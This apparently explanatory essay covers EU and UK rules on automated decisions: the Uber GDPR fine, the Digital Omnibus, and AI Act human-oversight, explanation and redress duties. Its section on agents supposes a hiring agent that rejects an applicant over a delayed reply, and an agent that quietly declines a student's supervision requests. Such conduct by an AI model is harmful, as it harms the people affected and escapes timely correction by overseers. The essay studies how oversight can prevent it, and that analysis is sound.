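On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. According to *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026), it is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the 1.2 billion euros that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023.

The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French regulator on behalf of 171 Uber drivers in France. The AP led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

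Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and their customer ratings. If it detected possible fraud or the ratings were too low, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that Uber had taken these decisions fully automatically, in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR, and had told drivers too little about the automation. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being".

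In 2021 the lower court in Amsterdam had considered a temporary block too short to have a significant effect. The AP looked instead at the driver's lost income. A driver flagged by the software for inflating fares with detours may have an innocent explanation, such as a closed bridge, but he loses income he needs for expenses such as rent while he waits for someone to hear it.

Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate. It said that its current policies include human review and let drivers contest suspensions, and that it no longer uses automated systems alone to deactivate accounts permanently. This last assurance does not cover temporary deactivation, although the AP accepts that Uber has stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

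The GDPR caps such fines at 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about 44.5 billion euros, so the maximum was roughly 1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that. Rijo notes that the same group of drivers had prompted two earlier Dutch fines. Gore-Langton puts these at 10 million euros for breaches of drivers' privacy rights and 290 million for sending their data to the United States.

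The drivers' complaint has led to more than 1.1 billion euros in fines, but none of that money compensates them for lost income, so they would have to claim damages separately. Still, 171 people changed how one of the world's largest platforms treats its drivers, and none of them had that much power when the app locked them out. They needed an organisation to complain for them, and the decision came more than three and a half years after the conduct ended.

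### A stricter rule for platform workers

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further than Article 22 for people who work through apps such as Uber's, including the self-employed. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally damaging. A platform cannot avoid this by relying on the worker's consent or on what its contract requires.

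The rule requires a person to decide whether to suspend a driver. Letting an employee veto a suspension that the software has already imposed isn't enough. The requirement burdens platforms, which need someone on duty to suspend a driver if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning.

The directive also lets workers request a review of decisions that software only supported, so involving a person does not remove the right to a review, as it can under Article 22. The platform must normally answer within two weeks.

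Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so a driver who wants to challenge a platform in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on existing national law and the GDPR.

### A looser rule in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make most significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, as long as they have an ordinary legal ground for using the data and provide safeguards. The stricter approach now applies mainly to sensitive data.

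The safeguards require the organisation to give people information about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, a definition that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. But ministers can decide by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, so a future government could narrow the protection without a new Act.

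A British lender can therefore automate every loan refusal and have a person review only those that applicants contest. This may be no worse than the EU's rule for applicants who know their rights and have the energy to use them. But it gives less protection to applicants who assume that the computer must be right, because the lender does not have to justify the automation before refusing them.

### The Digital Omnibus

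In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The part that postponed some AI Act duties has become law. Negotiations continue on the part that would amend the GDPR, including Article 22.

The Commission's version changed the opening of the article from a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions to a rule that a significant decision may be based solely on automated processing "only where" an exception applies. This is still a prohibition, and arguably a clearer one. But it removed the word "right", even though other parts of the GDPR require organisations to help people exercise their rights under Article 22.

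The more important change was to the contract exception. The Commission kept the requirement that the decision be necessary for a contract, but added "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". On a strict reading of the current article, a bank can hardly call automation necessary if its clerks could assess loans just as well. Under the Commission's wording, the bank would have to show only that it needed to assess the applicant before lending, which is easy, and not that it needed software to do so.

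An accompanying recital adds that if several automated solutions are equally effective, the organisation should use the least intrusive one. This applies only to the choice between automated solutions, so it would not help an applicant who wanted a person to decide.

The exceptions for legal authorisation and explicit consent stayed the same, and people would keep the rights to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Nothing would change for Marta, because her city relies on legal authorisation. The change would mostly affect people dealing with private companies.

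#### Reactions to the proposal

EDRi (2026) warned that automation could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could be reduced to a formality. The first concern seems right, because the proposal would remove one of the main legal reasons for a company to keep people involved in routine decisions about contracts.

A lender that is unsure whether it may automate its decisions has a reason to employ clerks who approve whatever the software suggests, and then to argue that Article 22 does not apply. If the law clearly allowed the automation, the lender would not need these clerks, and it would have to give every applicant a way to contest the result. Applicants might well be better off with a proper appeal than with a clerk who barely looks at their case, but that depends on whether they use the appeal and whether the reviewer is any better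 than the clerk.

The Commission says the package simplifies the rules without weakening protection. *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible for consumer protection and justice, repeated in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation". This claim is only partly convincing for Article 22. The safeguards would remain, but a company could automate decisions that, on a strict reading, it must now leave to people unless another exception applies.

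The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the whole package in February 2026. The member states' negotiators drew on it when they revised the text that spring.

#### The member states' version

National governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22 from their first draft. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A milder version of the amendment returned in April. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for the negotiators, describes it as keeping both the prohibition and the reference to a right. The three exceptions stayed as they are in the GDPR. The clarification about contracts moved to recital 38, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even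 if a human could also take it.

The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), followed on 22 June. It kept the clarification in recital 38 and set out the safeguards again in full.

Supporters of reform were unhappy with the Council's general approach. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objected that much of the reform had moved into recitals and guidance. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that companies would face uncertainty and depend more on non-binding guidance.

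Moving the rule to a recital may matter less for Article 22 than either side supposes, because judges use recitals to interpret unclear words, and "necessary" is unclear. A bank would cite recital 38 in court. The applicant would reply that legislators had considered putting the same rule in the article and chose not to, which is a reasonable argument but might not succeed.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment and objected to details of the cookie rules. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*,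 2026). The privacy organisation noyb fiercely attacked the part of the agreement on using personal data for AI, which its founder, Max Schrems, calls a "digital expropriation of Europeans" (noyb, *AI*, 2026).

The European Parliament had no position by late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*), and its political camps still disagreed widely earlier that month (Stroebele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). Rudl expects a position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council can begin negotiating a common text. Until they adopt one, the current Article 22 and the Court of Justice's broad reading of it continue to apply.

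## Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions in which no person takes a meaningful part. Article 14 of the AI Act instead addresses the risk that people cannot notice or correct what a high-risk AI system does while it is running. It requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 requires the deployer to appoint capable overseers.

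### What the provider must build in

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives the current wording. Human oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight covers both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter treating a rough ranking as a final decision.

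The provider can build safeguards into the system where technically feasible, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or both. A company selling housing-benefit software could program it to hold back any refusal based on incomplete records. The company could also instruct the city using the software to check a sample of refusals every week. The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

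The system must also enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things. For Brandt, the official who confirms refusals of housing support, they would look roughly like this:

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it misbehaves. Brandt should know, for instance, if it performs badly on self-employed applicants.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.
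3. Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows 0.7 beside Marta's name, Brandt needs to know whether she has a 70 per cent chance of being eligible or has scored higher than 70 per cent of applicants.
4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. For benefits software, a safe state would presumably mean that existing payments continue while new refusals wait.

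The requirement on automation bias is the weakest of these. A provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias, and might argue that a warning on the screen and a page in the manual are enough. But an overseer who is aware of the bias may still fail to resist it. The power to override is much stronger, but nothing in Article 14 obliges Brandt to use it when Marta's refusal looks wrong.

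Inspectors will also find it easier to check for features than for results. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) proposes a list of checks for each of the Act's main requirements. On oversight, an assessor would confirm that a human can take control at any time, that staff can supervise the system and intervene, and that tamper-evident logs record what it does. All of the oversight checks examine features and procedures. None tests whether overseers catch errors, so a system could pass even if they never override it when they should.

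### The two-person check

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If a stadium lawfully used such a system and it identified a visitor as a banned hooligan, the stewards could not throw him out until two trained employees had each confirmed the match, though the employees would not have to ask him who he was.

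Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop, who must approve a decision before it takes effect, to a gate, and a person on the loop, who monitors the system and can intervene, to a switch. Most of Article 14 concerns people on the loop. The two-person check puts people in the loop and requires both to approve.

The check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate in those areas. This exception is large, since police and border authorities are among the most likely users of the technology and a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

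Article 26 partly makes up for the exception to the two-person check that Article 14 normally requires when police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person. They need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours, except when they are initially identifying a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. They also may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, though a check by one officer might satisfy this rule.

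### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to follow the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Brandt has the authority to overturn refusals, and a course could give him the training, but he has only one minute per file. Article 26 sets no maximum caseload and leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. The best argument against the city would be that the "support" Article 26 requires includes enough time to do the job. That seems right, but a court would have to decide how much time is enough.

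The deployer must also monitor the system, keep any logs under its control for at least six months, and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. A bank can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules of financial services law. Those rules exist largely to keep banks sound, so a bank that follows them may give little attention to applicants it wrongly refused.

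Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of systems for the listed uses must tell people if a system makes or helps make decisions about them. But if the city suspends its software because of a fault, Article 26 does not require it to contact the people it has already refused.

### Taking part in a decision and being able to intervene

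Baum and Laux use the distinction between gates and switches to compare Article 22 of the GDPR with Article 14 of the AI Act. Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was part of the decision, while Article 14 depends on whether a human could effectively intervene. They think Article 14 may therefore offer the stronger protection.

Hiring tools are a good test of human oversight. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) describes a typical one. The software extracts information from CVs and job descriptions, converts it into numbers, scores each applicant by how well the two match, and produces a ranked shortlist. A recruiter makes the final choice.

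Suppose a company uses software to rank 400 applications for one job. A recruiter named Novak reads the top 20 and invites five people to interviews, and the other 380 get an automatic rejection. One of them is Ines, who has exactly the right experience. The software ranked her 183rd because it jumbled the two columns of her CV and lost most of her work history.

How Article 22 applies depends largely on what counts as the decision. Novak takes part in choosing the new employee, since the company cannot fill the job without him, but the software selects the CVs he reads without his involvement. If the Court of Justice applied its SCHUFA reasoning, it could well treat the ranking itself as a decision, because Novak draws strongly on it. The company would then need one of the three exceptions, and if it relied on contract or consent, Ines could demand that a person look at her application.

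The same tool could comply with Article 14 without anyone reading Ines's CV. It might show the extracted text beside the original, warn Novak when the extraction is uncertain, and let him open any application and move it up the list. According to Baum and Laux, an overseer doesn't have to be involved in every decision.

If Novak is good at his job, this might still help Ines more than Article 22 would. He could read 30 low-ranked CVs before the rejections go out, find the problem with columns and help everyone it affected, including people who would never have complained. Baum and Laux count a check on a batch as real-time oversight if the overseer can still change the results before they take effect, as Novak can here.

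Suppose the company drops the sampling and has Novak click "confirm" on all 380 rejections in ten minutes. Baum and Laux argue that a rubber stamp like this can satisfy the wording of Article 22 but provides no oversight. They are right about the wording, but the contrast is less sharp in practice, because the data protection authorities' guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling on Uber both require meaningful involvement. Novak's clicks would almost certainly fail that test too.

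The remaining difference is that Article 22 protects Ines individually, whereas under Article 14 Novak can let her rejection stand and still be a good overseer of the system as a whole.

#### Overseers who see what the software sees

Novak may also lose the ability to judge applicants independently, as anyone can after years of working with a predictive model. A recruiter who has only met candidates the software ranked highly might come to judge all candidates by the software's criteria.

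One remedy is to separate the roles. Someone other than Novak could look for patterns across thousands of rankings, and a third person could check that the company follows the law. If the recruiter is the only plausible overseer, Baum and Laux suggest designing the system to show when his judgment differs from an independent benchmark.

Another obstacle arises before the tool reaches Novak. Many hiring tools now run on another company's language model. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with a bank's compliance and software teams, found that the tool's provider may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies. The provider remains legally responsible for the finished tool, but it can hardly explain to Novak why the model scored one CV above another if the model's developer won't share enough information or nobody knows the reason. This weakens Novak's oversight,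 which in turn affects Ines.

### Whose agency Article 14 protects

Article 14 gives power to the overseer but does not cover Ines's ability to understand, influence, contest or reverse her rejection. Buscemi and colleagues' list includes consent, personal preferences and the ability to opt out under "user autonomy". They take these from the GDPR, an auditing manual and academic work rather than from Article 14, and it is unclear whether a job applicant would count as a user.

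This is arguably enough. The AI Act is largely a product safety law, and such laws are not expected to give the people they protect a right of appeal. Other rules deal with individual complaints, including Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. Oversight can also help people who do not use their individual rights because they do not know that something went wrong. Ines does not know that the software jumbled her CV, but Novak can compare the original with the extracted text and act before she is harmed.

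The comparison with brakes fails on an important point. A driver and a pedestrian both want the brakes to work, whereas Novak's company wants to fill a job cheaply and loses very little by overlooking Ines if the five people he interviews are good. Novak may use his power to override conscientiously, never use it, or use it to move a friend's nephew up the list. Article 14 does not require him to listen to applicants, and Article 26 does not require the company to pass their objections on to him. Ordinary private employers are also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which the company would otherwise have to plan for complaints.

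The argument that human oversight is sufficient is convincing if the aim is to reduce errors across many applicants, provided that overseers catch those errors, which experiments give some reason to doubt. If the aim is active human agency, the argument is unconvincing because Ines depends entirely on Novak's diligence. Requiring deployers to send objections from affected people to an overseer with the authority to act on them would be a modest change that connects the two aims. It would also help Novak, since applicants' complaints about missing work history could help reveal a broken CV reader.

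### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed those for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Parliament approved the amendment on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, as the National Law Review reported. The legislators said the delay was needed mainly because the technical standards were late, as were the national authorities responsible for enforcing the rules.

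The Omnibus left the text of Article 14 unchanged, but several of its other changes affect oversight:

- Systems already on the market get a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a hiring tool before the duties apply, it can generally keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting them, until it significantly changes the design. Providers often update software, so the exemption may be short-lived. It still gives them a reason to launch early and to call later updates minor.
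- Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They must take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The training requirement for overseers of high-risk systems in Article 26 is separate and remains.
- A narrower definition of "safety component" leaves out software meant only for convenience, efficiency or assistance, so fewer products will need oversight under the Act.
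- Machinery moves to its own safety law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI there, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The standard for oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining how effective it must be. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. They are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

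Work on the standards is well behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver them by April 2025, and later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut the two bodies agreed on in October 2025. Some delayed drafts can skip the final formal vote if they get a positive result in the public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. Any comments then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

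A single draft standard originally covered human oversight, logging and transparency. Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3, which was published on 7 August 2026 and was open for public enquiry until 7 October, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards institute, DIN. The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance for all sectors, and DIN says it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. It may therefore help a provider design Novak's screen, but it is less likely to settle how many CVs his employer can expect him to check.

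The standard on quality management is further along. It finished its public enquiry in January 2026 and gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. If the oversight standard moves at the same pace, it would gain legal effect in about July 2027. Providers of hiring tools would then have roughly five months to adapt their products, a short time for a large system.

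### Agents that act in many steps

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, using tools such as email and databases, with little human involvement. The AI Act does not define them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) argues that the Act still covers agents, because its definition of an AI system includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy". An agent that screens CVs, chats with candidates, schedules interviews and drafts rejections is high-risk, just as a simple ranking tool is.

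Suppose the company gives Novak such an agent. It reads Ines's CV correctly this time and emails her a question about a gap in her employment. She is travelling and doesn't reply for two days. The agent takes this as a lack of interest, gives the last interview slot to someone else and sends her a polite rejection.

Novak must be able to override or reverse the system's "output", but it is hard to say what the output is, because the rejection resulted from several earlier steps, each minor and more or less defensible. By the time he sees the rejection, the slot has gone and Ines has read the email. The stop button is also less useful. If he halts the agent halfway through, some applicants will have invitations, others will be waiting for replies, and somebody will have to work out what a safe state would be.

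In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain why the usual forms of oversight don't suit AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every action, she might as well answer the messages herself. If she only reviews overall patterns afterwards, she may discover too late that the agent has been declining a student's requests for supervision as low priority. Each refusal looked minor, but together they left the student without supervision.

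They propose that people do more of the oversight in advance. The person in charge writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the agent must hand a matter back to a human. The agent works within these limits, and afterwards the person reads the record of what it did and revises the instructions. Novak could instruct his agent never to treat a slow reply as a lack of interest, and to hand back any CV it cannot read with confidence.

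Baum and colleagues argue that this can satisfy Article 14. Readable records would help overseers monitor the agent, and instructions that include reasons would help them interpret what it does. Being able to revise those instructions, together with automatic safeguards, would let them override and stop it. Their mapping leaves out automation bias, which is a notable omission because someone who reads hundreds of plausible log entries could easily start trusting them.

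It is also uncertain who would be responsible. The deployer would probably have to write the instructions under Article 26, while the provider would have to build an agent that can follow them. But a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties under Article 25, and Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing detailed instructions could count as a substantial modification. That possibility could perversely lead a company to keep its instructions vague to avoid the extra duties.

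The proposal has other limits. It acknowledges that written instructions and regular inspections can become empty formalities. Its theory of responsibility covers only a single person in charge of an agent, leaving institutions for later work. Most deployers of high-risk systems are institutions, so the theory does not yet fit the cases that matter most under the AI Act. The student and Ines should both be able to demand an answer, but to do so they need recognised standing to object and the resources to use it, as well as good records.

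Nannini and colleagues also point out that an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates memories and adjusts to results. Novak may train on an agent in March and oversee one that behaves quite differently in June. They conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that if effective oversight needs advance control and present agents cannot support it, organisations should postpone high-risk uses until agents can.

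In early 2026 the Commission's AI Office had still published no guidance specifically on AI agents, and its help desk called its thinking on them "only preliminary", according to Nannini and colleagues. But Article 14 already requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy, so regulators could require more oversight of agents without new legislation.

For hiring, they could start by requiring a recruiter to approve any rejection, the step that matters most to Ines, before it goes out. The agent could still arrange interviews and answer routine questions by itself. Novak would need the agent's record of the unanswered email and enough time to read it, or he would be back to clicking "confirm".

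## Explanation, challenge and redress

If Novak never notices that the software jumbled Ines's CV, Ines has to act for herself. She needs an explanation of how the company and its software reached the result, in terms she can follow. She also needs a way to contest the rejection, so that someone reviews it. If the rejection was wrong, she needs redress, such as an interview, a corrected record or compensation.

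Explanation, challenge and redress are each of little use without the others. With only an explanation, Ines would know why she was rejected but could not change the outcome. With an appeal but no explanation, she would probably write that she is well qualified, because she would not know to mention the columns in her CV. A reviewer reading the same jumbled text would then reject her again. With both but no redress, the reviewer would agree that the software had made a mistake but do nothing to put it right. A compensation scheme would not help her if she never found out about the mistake.

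### A procedure for contesting decisions

Fanni and colleagues took their recommended procedure from Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight voluntary principles for AI, including contestability, and asked for comments. The three researchers read the 116 published submissions and analysed the 65 that discussed challenging decisions or putting them right.

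The procedure they drew from these submissions starts with four policy questions:

- **What can people contest?** The government had suggested the "use or output of the algorithm". Many submissions wanted to add the training data, the decision rules and the part played by staff.
- **Who can contest?** Some people lack the money or ability to do it themselves, so several submissions wanted class actions or representatives. Victoria's information commissioner would have included people whom a system might affect in future.
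- **Who answers?** One group of academics proposed whoever has the power to fix the problem or pay for it.
- **What kind of review?** The organisation can review its own decision, which is practical because it can also reverse it. An ombudsman, regulator or court is more independent, but courts are slow and expensive.

Once someone has settled these questions, the organisation makes its decision, notifies the affected person and tells her that she can contest it. It explains the decision so that she can judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. If she asks for a review, the reviewer makes a new decision, and she can keep appealing until no appeals remain.

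This procedure summarises what people asked for, and nobody had tested it. Most submissions came from academics and companies, few of whom are likely to be refused housing support by an automated system. The submitters disagreed about who should review decisions, and none described in detail how a person would ask for a review. Fanni and colleagues also wrongly state that people in Australia had legislative safeguards. The principles were voluntary, and many submitters objected to that. The four questions are still useful, because one can ask them of any law.

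### What counts as an explanation

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant an explanation of the individual result or only a general description of the system. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in favour of individual explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

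A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. When CK asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

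An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK a sufficient explanation. The city of Vienna had to enforce the final ruling, but decided that the company had done its duty, although the company had disclosed nothing new. CK went to court again. The judges appointed an expert, who concluded that she should get her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the company should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

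The Court of Justice required a fuller explanation than the company had offered, but less than the expert had required. A company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because people could not follow them. Complex software does not excuse a company from this duty. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the score it had disclosed, the company must explain the difference.

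The judges added that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed her result. This advice is practical for a company, but it gives her only part of what she needs. Lyons and colleagues discuss a similar tool, which lists changes that would turn a refusal into an acceptance. They cite Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano, who point out that such a list assumes the refusal was correct. If CK is told "You would have passed with 200 euros more income", she learns how to pass next time but not whether the model's decision was fair.

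The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025, more than five years after CK first won, and the case then went back to Vienna.

### One refused loan

Suppose Katja applies online for a loan of 5,000 euros to buy a car, on 1 December 2026, in a country that has adopted the new consumer credit rules. The bank's software refuses her within seconds because a credit bureau has given her a low score. The score is low because her file wrongly lists a phone bill as unpaid, and because the bureau's model treats her three house moves in two years, all for work, as a sign of risk.

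Under those rules, the bank must tell her how to contest the refusal, and she can demand an explanation and a human review. The employee who handles her request may see only that the bureau's score fell below the bank's limit. He could lend to her anyway, but the law doesn't require him to. The directive sets no deadline for the review, so the car may well be gone before she hears back.

Katja next asks the bureau to explain her score. Because the bank relied so heavily on the score, the SCHUFA judgment obliges the bureau to explain it. The bureau has one month to reply, or three if the request is complicated. Katja learns that the phone bill and the moves counted against her. She can send the receipt and demand a correction, which the bureau must normally pass on to the bank. The bank does not have to reopen her application, but she can apply again with a better score. This is probably the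 best result she can hope for, and it might take only a few weeks.

The moves are a harder problem because the record of them is accurate, so there is nothing to correct. She can use the safeguards in Article 22 to have someone at the bureau review her score and to explain that she moved for work. But the reviewer may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the model worked as intended.

If the bureau refuses to answer or gives a vague reply, Katja can complain to the data protection authority for free. She can go to court if the authority hasn't told her about the progress or outcome of her complaint within three months. The authority can order the bureau to explain the score or correct the file, and can impose a fine, but it can't make the bank lend her money. The woman in the SCHUFA case waited about 20 months for the authority's decision.

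### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when it makes a decision about them based on the output of a listed high-risk system. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text.

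Article 86's main advantage over the GDPR is that it also covers decisions in which a person took a meaningful part. Ines could ask what role the ranking had played even if Novak had read every CV. But the accompanying recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 171*), so an employer could argue that Article 86 does not apply because the ranking was just one consideration among several.

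Article 86 also doesn't entitle anyone to a review of the decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right to an explanation. Katja gains little from it, since the GDPR and the credit rules already entitle her to an explanation. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the European consumer federation that campaigned for the article, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. That is the right aim, but a bank could try to satisfy the article's wording by saying only that software assessed the applicant's creditworthiness and that the score was below the bank's limit.

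AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, warns that operators could avoid the duty by arguing that their system is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares a human assessment. The risk is real for tools that sort documents or check forms, but it should not affect Katja, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, as a credit score does.

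It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but that the 2026 amendment postponed three sections of Chapter III for listed uses until December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, under the heading "Remedies" (European Commission, *Article 86*), so Katja could argue that she already has the right. The bank would answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules in Chapter III apply. Both readings are defensible, so she would be wise to rely on the credit rules and the GDPR.

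Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the AI Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. Katja doesn't have to show that the infringement affected her, and a charity or a rival bank could complain too. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article sets no deadline and doesn't entitle her to a decision on her own case. Most of the duties a bank might breach don't apply until December 2027, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum, several countries haven't yet appointed the authorities they need. Her complaint would be most useful if many other people had complained about the same software.

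### Compensation

Suppose that while she waits, Katja borrows from another lender and pays 400 euros more in interest. The GDPR lets her claim damages from the bureau, but she has to prove that the bureau broke the rules and that this caused her loss, and the bureau holds most of the evidence.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to address this sort of difficulty. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission expected this to help, among others, people who were discriminated against when employers used AI in recruitment. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

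The new Product Liability Directive did become law, and it applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault, and courts can ease the burden of proof in complex cases. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. Katja would therefore have a strong claim if software in a smart heater burned down her kitchen, but no claim under the directive if a scoring model wrongly cost her 400 euros.

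### Better rights over a video than over a loan

Suppose Katja also posts a video criticising the bank, and a large platform removes it as harassment. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform must send her a statement of reasons. In it, the platform must give the facts and the rule it relied on, state whether software detected the video or decided to remove it, and tell her how to contest the removal. She then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the complaint process, so software can't decide her complaint alone.

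If the platform rejects her complaint, she can take it to a certified outside body for free or for a small fee. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. The platform must cooperate in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision, and she can still go to court.

These rules deal with problems that people used to face regularly. Lyons and colleagues cite a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's decision. Many of them had received no instructions on how to appeal, or no answer when they did.

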